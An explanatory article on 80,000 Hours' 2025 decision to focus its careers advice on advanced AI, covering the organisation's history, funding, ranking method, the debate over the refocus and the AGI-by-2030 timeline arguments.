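# 80,000 Hours' 2025 decision to focus on the transition to advanced AI

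## 80,000 Hours before the refocus

80,000 Hours is a non-profit organisation in London that gives free advice on how to do good with a career. It publishes articles and a podcast, lists jobs and talks to people one to one. On 20 March 2025 it announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, though definitions differ and stricter ones tend to imply a later arrival. Articles on other subjects would stay online, but 80,000 Hours would publish few new ones. This refocus mattered well beyond its staff of about 37, because many people had come to rely on it for general advice on doing good.

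### Founders, movement and money

Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, started the organisation in 2011. The EA Forum's *80,000 Hours*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, dates the founding to July and gives High Impact Careers as the name for about the first year. The current name refers to the number of hours in a working life, at forty hours a week, fifty weeks a year, for forty years. The organisation credits its inspiration to a paper by MacAskill on replaceability, the idea that if one person turns down a job, someone else will usually take it, so a person may add less good by taking the job than the job itself does. Its advice is mainly for graduates aged about 20 to 40.

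Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. In *Will MacAskill*, a profile on the movement's website, MacAskill recalls that he and others began with charitable giving, moved on to careers, and then asked which global problems were most urgent. People who cared about all three formed the movement. 80,000 Hours is therefore one of the projects from which EA grew, and it has since been one of the most common routes into the movement.

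People in EA use the term "cause area" for a broad problem to work on, such as global health, animal welfare or risks from AI. In its announcement of March 2025, 80,000 Hours called its goal cause-impartial, meaning it will support work in whichever cause area does the most good, without favouring any in advance. A cause-impartial organisation may therefore work on a single problem if it judges that problem to be the best use of its effort.

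80,000 Hours had changed its advice before the refocus. In its early years it strongly emphasized earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. From about 2015 it gave this path less weight and recommended direct work in research, advocacy and policy.

80,000 Hours' *Our donors* reports that the organisation had received about £45 million in donations by January 2026. Over £20 million came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The grantmaker was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). No other donor has given more than £2 million. Open Philanthropy was at first wary of being the dominant donor. In 2017 it planned to give no more in the following year than 80,000 Hours had raised from others, and the grant that followed was $510,000. Its later grants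 were much larger, including two for general support that it put at $4.25 million together and one of $2.4 million for marketing in October 2023.

### How it ranked problems

80,000 Hours began with global health. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd describes data that the philosopher Toby Ord showed him on the cost-effectiveness of health treatments. The best treatments in the sample did about 60 times as much good per dollar as the median. The original analysis contained errors that inflated the top result, but the best treatments remained far ahead after correction. Todd combined an estimate that money goes roughly 20 times as far among the world's poorest people as among the poor of rich countries with an estimate that choosing the best interventions gives perhaps another factor of five, and concluded that a change of focus could multiply a person's expected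 impact by about 100.

Todd and his colleagues reasoned that if changing problems once could make that much difference, changing again might do more. They turned to factory farming, where the number of animals is vast and philanthropic funding is about $400 million a year, and then to future generations. At one generation per century, 100 million years would hold a million generations. If those generations matter, the worst events are human extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The risks of such events are called existential risks. Todd compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second is about 1% worse if only people now alive are counted, but far worse if everyone who might have lived later is included. The view that helping those future people should be a key moral priority is called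 longtermism.

*Want to do good?*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' career guide, explains the three factors the organisation uses to compare problems. Scale is how much better the world would be without the problem. Neglectedness is how few people and dollars already go towards it, which matters because the first people to work on a problem take the easiest opportunities. Solvability, or tractability, is how much progress further effort would bring. A reader choosing a career also considers personal fit, which can outweigh a moderate difference between problems.

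80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns this into arithmetic. The quantity of interest is the good that one extra person does, and it is the product of three ratios:

(good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort ÷ extra person)

The ratios represent scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order, and their intermediate terms cancel when multiplied. The scores are logarithmic because problems differ by factors of thousands. Two extra points mean ten times as much, so adding scores is equivalent to multiplying ratios. For example, spending on global health is about $300 billion a year, while spending against factory farming is under $100 million. Factory farming is therefore over 1,000 times more neglected, a difference of more than six points.

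Robert Wiblin, a member of staff, scored AI risk in an early profile. He gave it 15 out of 16 for scale, based on an estimated 1–10% chance that machine intelligence would cause a serious catastrophe within 100 years. He gave it 8 out of 12 for neglectedness, based on annual funding of $10 million, and 4 out of 8 for solvability, guessing that doubling the effort would remove about 1% of the risk. On the published rubric, a scale score of 15 falls between a 1% and a 10% reduction in extinction risk, at about 3%, so removing 1% of the problem would reduce extinction risk by about 0.03%. A neglectedness score of 8 corresponds to about 100 full-time workers, so doubling the effort would take another 100 people, each reducing the risk by about 0.0003%, or one part in 300,000. 80,000 Hours warns against putting weight on absolute figures like this and prefers to compare problems by their total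 scores.

Even the comparisons rest on judgement. Defining a problem narrowly can raise its score, so malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole. Solvability is usually the hardest factor to estimate, because it concerns work that nobody has done yet. The result depends most on how one weighs present benefits against the survival of civilisation. In the rubric, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1% earns as many points as saving 100 million years of healthy life every year, illustrated by a cure for cancer. 80,000 Hours calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain, and says it judges scale in practice by what matters most for future generations. A reader who gives those generations less weight can use the same method with a different measure of scale, and will find a smaller gap between AI and global health.

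EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that AI came first of ten areas in the organisation's 2016 ranking and, on the organisation's own assumptions, scored over a thousand times higher than health in the developing world, which came last. AI has kept first place ever since. According to 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), the profile behind the ranking dealt mainly with the possibility that powerful AI might develop goals that conflicted with human interests. Practical work had begun a year before the ranking, and 80,000 Hours (2016) counted 46 people with a relevant technical background who had changed their plans towards AI safety research because of its advice.

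None of this required AGI to be close, and Wiblin's estimate covered a whole century. Estimates of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive are usually called AI timelines. Transformative AI is AI that affects society as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it meets a definition of AGI. Scores for scale, neglectedness and solvability do not by themselves show how quickly an organisation must act, and for most of the years after 2016 80,000 Hours ranked AI first while continuing to cover its other subjects. A topic archive on its website, *World problems*, lists 69 items on global health, 43 on engineered pandemics, 34 on nuclear war and 28 on factory farming. 80,000 Hours conceded in its 2025 announcement that the effort it put into AI had varied from year to year and from programme to programme.

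### Programmes and size

80,000 Hours had six programmes by 2025. The website carries a career guide, reviews of particular careers, and problem profiles, which each assess a global problem and how to work on it. The podcast, which began in 2017, consists of long interviews with people who work on such problems. The video programme, whose head started in February 2025, makes films for YouTube. The job board lists vacancies that staff consider useful for their direct effect or for the skills they build. Advisers hold free one-to-one calls with applicants. Headhunting, renamed sourcing by mid-2025, gives employers lists of promising candidates. 80,000 Hours started it in 2018, paused it in January 2021 because advising looked more cost-effective, and resumed it in 2023.

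In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours gives these figures for the organisation as a whole:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors (full-time equivalents) | 14.7 | 16.1 | 24.1 | 33.96 | 36.81 |
| Costs (US dollars, estimated) | $3.15M | $3.41M | $6.66M | $9.09M | $10.38M |
| Engagement hours | not available | not available | 445,955 | 531,374 | 578,733 |

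In four years the staff grew two and a half times and costs more than tripled. Between 2022 and 2024, costs rose by 56%, while engagement hours, the organisation's estimate of the time people spend reading, watching or listening to its content, rose by 30%. A commenter on the forum summary that 80,000 Hours (2025) posted calculated that the cost per engagement hour had risen from about $15 to about $18. This is a crude measure of efficiency because costs include advising and the job board, whereas engagement hours exclude both, along with most of the time that came from paid marketing.

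Marketing accounted for a good part of the spending, at about $3 million in 2024. Over two and a half years, the organisation spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and sponsorship of YouTube channels. An internal analysis in the second quarter of 2025 suggested that the advertisements were not attracting the most promising users as cheaply as the organisation wanted, and it decided to cut the marketing budget to about $1 million a year. According to the review, its brevity makes it more positive than it would otherwise be.

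### FTX, a new chief executive and independence

Todd ran 80,000 Hours for ten years. In May 2022, 80,000 Hours (2022) announced that his chief of staff, Howie Lempel, would succeed him. Lempel said he did not expect major changes in strategic direction. That November, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud, had been a prominent supporter of effective altruism and an early donor to 80,000 Hours. His trading firm, Alameda Research, had donated in 2018 and 2019. In 2023, 80,000 Hours published a new edition of its career guide, which used him as a cautionary tale in its discussion of earning to give.

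The collapse also led to the departure of the organisation's chief executive. 80,000 Hours was not then a separate legal entity but part of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States that also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income. Lempel left to run the British charity on an interim basis, and Brenton Mayer stood in for him at 80,000 Hours from late 2022. In October 2023 Lempel decided not to return. He explained in Effective Ventures' *Announcing Rob Gledhill as the new CEO of EV UK* that he had accepted a post at Open Philanthropy. *80,000 Hours is looking for a new CEO* (80000_Hours, 2023) listed setting the strategy first among the job's duties. The organisation said that more than a year without a permanent chief executive had made ambitious long-term plans harder.

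In January 2024 the boards of Effective Ventures approved Niel Bowerman as CEO of 80,000 Hours after a selection committee that included MacAskill chose him. Bowerman, who has a doctorate in climate physics, had joined the staff in 2017 and overseen the growth of the job board. According to 80,000 Hours, he also published an article on working in US AI policy in January 2019. Wiblin (2024) wrote in *Announcing Niel Bowerman as the next CEO of 80,000 Hours* that the committee expected him to shift the organisation's strategy "to keep up with events in the world". According to the review of 2025, the stability after his appointment gave the organisation room to develop its strategic focus.

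80,000 Hours had separate reasons for leaving Effective Ventures. It had considered leaving at various points over three years and looked into it again in May 2023. In December, its *Announcing our plan to become an independent organisation* said it wanted a governing structure that suited its purpose, operations built around its own staff, and less exposure to the financial, legal and reputational troubles of its sister projects. The same month, Effective Ventures' *EV updates* reported that its two charities had paid the FTX bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, and that all their projects would become independent.

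The process ended on 1 April 2025 with two British bodies. 80,000 Hours Limited, a non-profit but not a registered charity, runs the programmes. The 80,000 Hours Foundation, a registered charity, receives donations and owns the intellectual property. A staff member explained on the forum that the Charity Commission does not treat some of the work, such as advising a person considering a job at a for-profit company, as clearly charitable, and that donations to a body that is not a charity lose much of their tax advantage.

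The first directors of 80,000 Hours Limited included a deputy director at the UK government's AI Security Institute, a former chief executive of METR (which measures what AI systems can do), and a former manager of the advising team who was then a senior programme associate at Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours' funder (80,000 Hours, 2025). The organisation did not expect independence to change its programmes. The changes in 2025 came from the refocus, which it had announced twelve days before the separation was complete.

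## The March 2025 announcement and the argument for it

80,000 Hours announced the refocus on the EA Forum in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025), a post under its own name and that of its chief executive. The organisation would direct its "proactive effort" at helping people to make the arrival of AGI safe, and would keep its existing content available. The word "proactive" matters because the decision concerned new staff time, and existing articles take little work to leave online.

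Bowerman set four goals for 2025:

- Develop deeper views about the biggest risks of advanced AI and how to reduce them, by giving staff more time to study the subject.
- Explain to people why and how they can help, through written resources, the podcast and the new video programme.
- Connect users with useful jobs, by expanding headhunting, approaching promising people directly and drawing more attention to the most important vacancies.
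- Build an internal culture to match, with faster work, more automation and more staff, above all staff who produce content.

### What would stop and what would stay

80,000 Hours said it would do "little to no investigation" into careers unrelated to AI and would put less effort into building the effective altruism community. Readers could assume it would publish no new articles on unrelated topics for the foreseeable future, and it might make its older ones less prominent. The job board would still list other roles but apply a higher bar to them. A new edition of the career guide, which already had a book deal, would go ahead.

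80,000 Hours accepted that the causes it was leaving would become more neglected. It invited others to start projects in those areas, such as a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security, and named two existing careers organisations, Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers. It also said that some people trying to do as much good as possible should still work on something other than AI.

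To decide what fell within the new focus, staff would ask "How much does this work help make AI go better?" rather than how closely the work was related to AI. An article on engineered pandemics may qualify even if it hardly mentions AI, because advanced AI could make such pandemics more likely. A campaign against petty scams that use AI is closely related to AI but does little about the risks that worry 80,000 Hours. Arden Koehler, who leads the web programme, commented under Bowerman's post that working out how an indefinite pause in AGI development might succeed would be in scope, even though Koehler thought campaigning for a worldwide halt would be a bad strategy.

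Some cases were still judgement calls. A podcast guest with no connection to AI might bring in a large audience that later listens to episodes about AI. 80,000 Hours had also recently published an update on mirror biology, the study of organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, and it questioned whether similar updates would still be worth making.

Covering other causes takes more time away from AI in some programmes than in others. A week spent writing about factory farming is a week not spent writing about AI, whereas adding a global health vacancy to the job board takes little time from the search for AI vacancies. The decision would also change some programmes much more than others, because the advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI risk, while the podcast still covered a wide range of topics.

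### The argument, step by step

The announcement states its reasons in a few bullet points, and staff filled in others when they answered comments. In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI companies may develop AGI soon. 80,000 Hours considered AGI by 2030 plausible, which most of its staff would not have predicted five years earlier.
2. Advanced AI carries serious risks, and few people are working to reduce them.
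3. People have an unusual chance to influence the outcome now, before laws and norms settle.
4. 80,000 Hours can help more people take up this work.
5. Its staff is too small to cover AI well and other causes too.
6. The next hour of its effort should therefore go to AI.

The announcement makes empirical claims about how soon AGI might arrive, how open laws and norms are, how much the organisation influences careers, and what capacity it has. It links to forecasts and analyses for the 2030 date, but gives almost no evidence that there is a window of influence or that the organisation can use it. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, a later version on the 80,000 Hours website, replaces 2030 with "within the next decade". Chana Messinger, the head of the video programme, conceded in the thread that the post alone did not "fully make the case".

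Koehler gave the most concrete support for the claim about capacity, arguing that the website did not reflect that AGI might come soon or the variety of risks it might bring, and that a team of its size would need all its new writing capacity to fix this. Cody Fenwick, another staff member, gave a reason unrelated to capacity. He argued that honesty with readers required a change because staff believed the situation was urgent and the website did not convey this. His argument would hold even if articles on AI did no more good than articles on other subjects.

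Short timelines make the work more urgent, but they also make careers advice less valuable when it takes years to have an effect. A student who chooses a new degree because of an article may need several years to become useful, and if AGI arrives in five years, much of that effort will come too late. 80,000 Hours suggested that readers consider plans that would produce results sooner. According to its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it had already restarted headhunting partly because faster-acting programmes became more attractive as transformative AI seemed closer.

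The conclusion also depends on values. Choosing to spend an hour on AI rather than on, say, factory farming requires weighing a reduction in the risk of extinction against the suffering of animals alive today, and forecasts can't settle how to do that. A commenter on Bowerman's post, zdgroff, who works on AI full-time, argued that putting existential risk first requires longtermism and perhaps "fanatical" views, on which a tiny chance of an enormous outcome can outweigh a large and likely benefit. Koehler replied that the risks from AGI were high enough to make fanaticism unnecessary, though a person might need to care somewhat about future beings. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, argued that anyone can care about existential risk without being a longtermist, but that ranking it above everything else probably requires longtermism or something like it, because in the near term work on factory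 farming looks much more cost-effective, and the best global health charities probably do too.

80,000 Hours acknowledged that it was "taking a bet" that might not work out. It defended the choice on the evidence available at the time, weighing possible outcomes by their likelihood, so slow progress in AI would not prove that the decision had been a mistake. Koehler accepted that slow progress might damage the organisation's reputation, and thought it would probably be worse for the organisation's impact but better for the world. Bowerman told one critic that every option was a bet of some kind, because a broader website might leave visitors unaware of how urgent the staff thought AI was.

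The organisation also said that it was still cause-impartial. Larks, a commenter who supported the decision, pointed out that 80,000 Hours had always covered only the few causes it thought best, leaving out opera, beach cleaning and almost all the others people give to, and was now narrowing those few to one.

### An invented example

A small calculation shows how the date of AGI and the value of the work combine. Its numbers are inventions for illustration and come from no source. Suppose that an hour on AI content does 10 units of good if AGI comes soon and 1 unit if it does not. An hour on another cause does 3 units either way. If p is the probability that AGI comes soon, the hour on AI is worth 10p + (1 − p) on average. It beats the other hour when

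10p + (1 − p) > 3

The left-hand side simplifies to 1 + 9p, so the hour on AI does more good when p is greater than 2/9, or about 22%. If that hour does only 5 units of good when AGI comes soon, the condition becomes 1 + 4p > 3, and p has to exceed 50%. Two people who both put the chance of early AGI at 30% would then disagree about what to do if they differed on how much good the hour does when AGI comes soon. With the first set of numbers the hour on AI is worth 3.7 units, and with the second it is worth 2.2, compared with 3 for the alternative.

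The other two numbers matter as well:

| AI hour if AGI comes soon | AI hour if it does not | Hour on another cause | AI wins when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 | above 22% |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | above 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | above 44% |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | anything |

A reader who gives more weight to farmed animals might value the other hour at 5 units, which doubles the threshold to 44%. A reader who thinks work on AI is worth 4 units even if AGI comes late will choose AI whatever the forecast is. 80,000 Hours' history is closest to this last case, because it put AI first in 2016, when it did not expect AGI so early. It presumably valued work on AI above the alternatives even if AGI was far off, so a nearer date would strengthen a preference it already had.

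The gap between 10 and 1 is open to dispute. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a rough research note on the EA Forum, distinguishes a timeline's likelihood from its "leverage", roughly how much good an extra unit of effort does if that timeline is correct. It argues that the common assumption that effort has the most leverage when AGI is close overlooks major considerations on the other side.

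The model leaves out diminishing returns. It values every hour on AI equally, although the first good article on a neglected risk probably does more than the fiftieth. If p is 50%, the first hour in the original example is worth 5.5 units. Each added hour may be worth less than the one before, and once the value falls below 3 units, the next hour should go to the other cause. The calculation can therefore support spending the next hour on AI, but it doesn't show that every hour should go there. 80,000 Hours needs its claim about capacity to support that broader conclusion. If it is still far from covering AI well, it can spend many more hours on AI before another cause would offer more.

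It also leaves out that articles about other causes attract readers, some of whom later move to AI. Suppose this effect adds 2 units to the value of an hour spent on another cause if AGI comes soon. The condition becomes 1 + 9p > 3 + 2p, and the threshold rises from 22% to about 29%. Romain Barbe, who managed the French translation of the career guide, wrote in a comment on Bowerman's post that he had found 80,000 Hours while looking for ways to do good with his career, and was fairly sure he would have skipped a website specifically about AI. The largest share of his donations in the previous year had gone to AI.

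Koehler agreed that the audience might shrink, and hoped to gain new readers, such as older people who respond more to urgency. Fenwick accepted that losing the traditional audience might even reduce the organisation's impact on AI. Neither estimated how many people the organisation would lose or gain, which a reader would need to know to replace the invented 2 with a real figure.

### Whether the analysis was finished

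In mid-2025 the forum user Mjreard criticised the refocus in *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*. Mjreard argued that thorough comparison of causes was the core of effective altruism and had always been the main business of 80,000 Hours, but that the organisation was now "effectively saying the analysis is done" and would study only what to do within AI.

Mjreard anticipated the defence that the organisation was merely being more honest, since programmes of this kind had long judged themselves by how many people they moved into AI. Mjreard replied that this defence works only if getting more people into AI safety is the right goal. If the goal is to do the most good, a person with an unusual drive to help animals might do better by working on that, and a newcomer might find an error in the moral case for AI safety. Mjreard also worried that people who pursue influence to serve a larger purpose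 often end up pursuing influence alone, like a politician who compromises to win office and then keeps compromising.

Koehler replied that several of these worries were justified but that Mjreard had misdescribed 80,000 Hours. Koehler argued that no organisation can aim directly at "the good", so each chooses an intermediate result to pursue. For 80,000 Hours, this used to be career changes in any cause and was now helping people work on making AGI go well. The organisation still had the same reason for pursuing its chosen result and could still be wrong about it.

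Koehler gave two examples from inside the organisation. In an internal strategy document for the website, staff tracked three changes they hoped to see in readers: greater awareness of what transformative AI might do, more use of ideas such as impartiality and sensitivity to scale, and a better position in their careers. Pursuing all three would make the website more complicated and drive some readers away, but Koehler thought this was worthwhile because otherwise people might take any job with "AI safety" in its name. Bowerman had also spent several weeks on priorities within AI. He and his colleagues debated whether an extra person would do the most good by working on AI-assisted coups, the rights and welfare of digital minds, or catastrophic misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers never intended. Koehler concluded that the analysis was not finished.

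A commenter replied that the real issue was whether an organisation presents its method or its conclusion to the public, and asked who was left to teach the method if even 80,000 Hours led with the conclusion.

Koehler's reply answers only part of the criticism. Both examples concern choices within AI, or the habits of mind a reader brings to them, but Mjreard was mainly asking how AI compares with everything else. The announcement supports Mjreard on that question, since 80,000 Hours had said it would hardly investigate other careers. But 80,000 Hours did not stop making the comparison altogether. According to the September 2025 review, the web team revised the full list of pressing problems after the refocus and reordered it in line with the views of researchers on global catastrophic risks. An organisation can update a ranking this way with little new research of its own, but it is then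 less likely to discover that the ranking is wrong.

### Speed, automation and more staff

80,000 Hours treated the change of culture as part of a larger bet that AI would soon advance greatly. In its September 2025 review, it wrote that the refocus had gone well internally and seemed to have raised energy and excitement among the staff. This was its own impression, and the review cites no staff survey. According to the review, the operations team arranged weekly talks on AI and discussion groups, gave colleagues the best available AI tools and helped them work from offices shared with others in the field. The advising team hired a specialist to build tools with large language models, the technology behind modern chatbots. By early 2026 it had a test version of AdvisorBot, which helps people prepare for a call with an adviser, look for jobs and get advice.

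The headhunting team took automation furthest, then partly reversed course. In 2025 it built a system that could produce a list of candidates with as little as five minutes of human work, down from two to five hours. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025 reports that the team was shifting its focus to searches that people do with help from AI. It had decided that a few excellent searches for the most important employers were worth more than many good ones.

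The organisation also grew, reaching 50 "primary staff" in early 2026. Fifteen worked in operations, 12 in career services (the renamed group covering advising, the job board and headhunting), seven on the podcast, six on the website, four on video, three in marketing and three in the chief executive's office. The 2024 figure was 36.81, about 13 lower, but it included contractors and a share of the operations staff at Effective Ventures. "Primary staff" seems to exclude contractors, because the update mentions two long-standing contractors who had become primary staff. Growth on a consistent measure may therefore have been larger.

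In May 2026 Koehler advertised eight more positions and said staff capacity was one of the organisation's biggest bottlenecks. A reader asked why such a central organisation in effective altruism had only 50 staff after 15 years. Koehler answered that it had deliberately hired slowly and set a high bar, probably to excess, and that several changes of chief executive had made hiring harder. Koehler added that staff now thought not growing sooner had likely been a mistake. In August 2026 De Santis's post *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* advertised more jobs in headhunting and in the podcast team, by then called the studio team.

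80,000 Hours said in March 2025 that it could not cover AI well with the people it had. After this growth, it could in principle have resumed some work on other causes, but it put its new staff to work on AI and wanted more. By 2026 its capacity argument therefore depended less on staff size than on how much useful AI work it believed remained.

### The strategy page of May 2026

In May 2026, 80,000 Hours restated its strategy in narrower terms. The announcement had described the goal broadly as making the transition to AGI go well. The organisation now says it concentrates on "existential-scale issues" from advanced AI, and names power-seeking AI systems, extreme concentration of power among people, and biological risks that AI makes worse. It considers these the most pressing problems in the world "by a considerable margin". The focus therefore excludes harms from AI that fall far short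 of threatening humanity's future, even if they affect many people.

The page separates values from empirical claims more clearly than the announcement did. The values include concern for total long-term wellbeing, wherever a being lives and whatever it is made of, and the belief that improving the prospects of future generations is among the most morally important things people can do. The organisation also commits to weighing the expected effects of actions without taking the calculations literally, and to avoiding breaches of common-sense morality. The empirical claims are that AI is progressing rapidly, that highly capable systems could transform the world before it is ready, and that the result could be extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. Two further claims are that only a few thousand people work on the problem and that they can still influence laws, norms and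 institutions.

The page gives a later date for advanced AI than the announcement did, saying that AI systems able to do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks will likely exist by 2040, and potentially much sooner. A footnote says that 80,000 Hours chose a conservative date so that the page would not become outdated quickly, and that readers should not treat it as the organisation's current forecast. Even so, the organisation was willing to justify its focus publicly without relying on AGI arriving by 2030, which makes sense only if work on AI is quite valuable even when AGI comes late.

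The page lists the organisation's four main values: ambitious long-term impact; openness and honesty; a modest, scientific mindset; and a fast, innovative and AI-focused culture. It defines the target audience as students and professionals aged about 18 to 45, along with the language models that serve them. By the time the page appeared, 80,000 Hours had begun to publish shorter organisational updates every six months. As of September 2026, the latest update on its *Organisational reviews* page covered the second half of 2025, so the strategy page is its most recent full statement of direction.

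80,000 Hours describes itself there as cause-neutral, meaning it would change its priorities if it no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem. It had made a similar promise in March 2025, when it set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course and planned to identify signs that the strategy was failing. A commenter on Bowerman's post, untanglerfish, asked the organisation to commit in advance to restoring its broader focus under specific conditions, such as investment in AI falling below a stated sum or models failing to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. The strategy page contains no such commitment and does not list signs that the strategy is failing.

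## The forecast that AGI could arrive by 2030

80,000 Hours claimed in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was plausible, which is a weaker claim than saying it was likely. Someone who gives AGI a one-in-five chance of arriving by 2030 can call it plausible, and would not be proved wrong if it didn't arrive by then. Bowerman wrote that the announcement did not aim to defend the claim fully, and he linked to a Metaculus forecast, an analysis of the limits to scaling, statements by people at AI companies, and a report on the arguments for and against short timelines.

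### The four supports

Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from many people. The question here is when developers will first build, test and publicly announce a general AI system. A commenter on Bowerman's post objected that the question can resolve "yes" once a system passes a few benchmarks (standard tests), a robotics task and an imitation test, in which it has to pass for a person. Such a system might still be unable to do most jobs. Bowerman replied that the question was a mediocre proxy for AGI, and that he had included it to show how far forecasts had moved. By 80,000 Hours' count in March 2025, the average forecast had fallen in four years from about 50 years away to about five. The question could also resolve too late, because an AI system could do most office work and still fail the robotics task.

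Participants in the thread also discussed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which subject experts and people with strong forecasting records estimated the chances of global catastrophes. The tournament ended shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecasters could not take account of the progress that had changed minds at 80,000 Hours. A sceptic can reasonably answer that people with good forecasting records on other questions are less likely to overreact to a run of impressive results.

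The analysis of scaling came from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the money, chips and data going into AI. Such an analysis can show how long companies will be able to keep training larger models, but not whether those models will amount to AGI.

People inside AI companies were the most confident. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which Benjamin Todd first published for 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and updated in October 2026, collects statements by three chief executives. In January 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected "powerful capabilities" within two to three years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said three to five years, down from ten the previous autumn. They see unreleased systems before anyone else, but they also raise money on the strength of such predictions. Todd thinks their forecasts are too optimistic.

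The report on timelines came from another research organisation, Convergence Analysis. Bowerman disclosed in the post that its author, Zershaaneh Qureshi, was about to join 80,000 Hours. The four pieces of evidence are also not fully independent of one another, because Metaculus forecasters can read what chief executives say and what Epoch publishes, and a report that reviews the arguments draws on the same material.

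### The argument from growing inputs

Todd prefers to look at the inputs to AI and ask how long they can keep growing. The main input is computing power, or compute. According to 80,000 Hours, the compute used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year. Each year companies spend about 2.5 times as much, chips become about 1.3 times as powerful, and adapting them to AI adds another factor of 1.3, for a combined increase of about 4.2 times. Researchers also find better algorithms, which make the same compute go about three times as far each year. Together these give a twelvefold annual increase in what Todd calls effective compute.

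At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of 12⁵, or about 250,000, in five years. That is close to the 300,000-fold increase Todd estimates between GPT-2, which in 2019 could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. If the trend holds, a company could achieve a second increase of that size around 2028.

Larger models are one of four drivers of AI progress in the argument. Since 2024, companies have also trained models to reason by giving them problems with checkable answers and reinforcing the reasoning that led to correct ones. On a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer, GPT-4 did little better than guessing in 2023, while OpenAI's o1 scored 70% a year later. Models that reason more reliably can also think for longer before they go wrong, which is the third driver. The fourth is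 software that turns a model into an agent that can use tools and carry out a long series of steps.

Small gains in an agent's reliability at each step can greatly increase how often it completes a long task. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step task about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 99% per step, it will complete the task about 82% of the time. A system can therefore look useless for years and then become useful quite suddenly.

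The organisation METR tries to measure this progress. It gives models tasks in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, records how long each task takes a skilled person, and reports the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best models managed tasks of just under an hour, and Todd extrapolated to tasks of several weeks by the end of 2028. Progress has since been faster than the trend he used. The length doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled about every four months since. By September 2026 it had passed 16 hours, which is longer than METR's original tasks can measure well.

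Models could do tasks of about three hours at 80% reliability. A working month is about 160 hours, so reaching month-long tasks takes just under six doublings. At four months per doubling, that is a little under two years, which is how 80,000 Hours arrives at 2028.

There are good reasons not to equate this with doing a job for a month. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that METR's tasks are clearly specified and that coding is probably what AI does best. The people who set the human times are new to each codebase, and someone who knew the code might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. By METR's rule of thumb, a model that succeeds at half of its attempts completes about a third of the tasks every time, a third some of the time and a third never, so an employer couldn't replace an employee with it.

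### Why the years around 2030

Todd thinks researchers are most likely to reach AGI while compute and the research workforce are growing fastest, and that neither can keep growing at its present rate for much longer. He therefore argues against spreading the chance of AGI fairly evenly over the coming decades.

Until recently, AI companies could get more chips by taking capacity away from phones and other products. AI chips now use about half of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, so after one more doubling the supply will depend on how fast TSMC can build factories. Those factories need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, which may be able to support growth of only 20% a year in world chip production from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, compute would grow by about 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3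 = 1.56), which 80,000 Hours rounds to 50%. In recent years it has grown three- to fivefold a year.

The supply of electricity and researchers also limits AI progress. AI chips are on course to use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and another tenfold increase would take that to 40%. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. If the pool of researchers has to double every one to three years to keep algorithms improving, the field will eventually run out of suitable people.

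Todd concludes that the "moment of truth" will come between 2028 and 2032. By then, either AI systems will earn enough to pay for their own expansion and do enough research to make up for the shortage of researchers, or progress will slow. If growth in both compute and the research workforce slows sharply, an advance that used to take two years could take five to seven. On this view, AGI could still arrive in the 2040s, but would be less likely in any given year than now.

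The bottleneck argument is more robust than the forecast of AGI itself, because it relies on physical quantities that people can count. It shows that an unusually fast period of growth will end, but not how far AI will have got by then. Much depends on whether the objection Todd considers strongest is correct. He grants his critics that AI may become superhuman at mathematics and coding while remaining poor at long, ill-defined work, because companies can't easily train a model on tasks whose results nobody can quickly check. Many jobs consist largely of such work. If coding takes half of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer's output rises by a factor of only 1.8.

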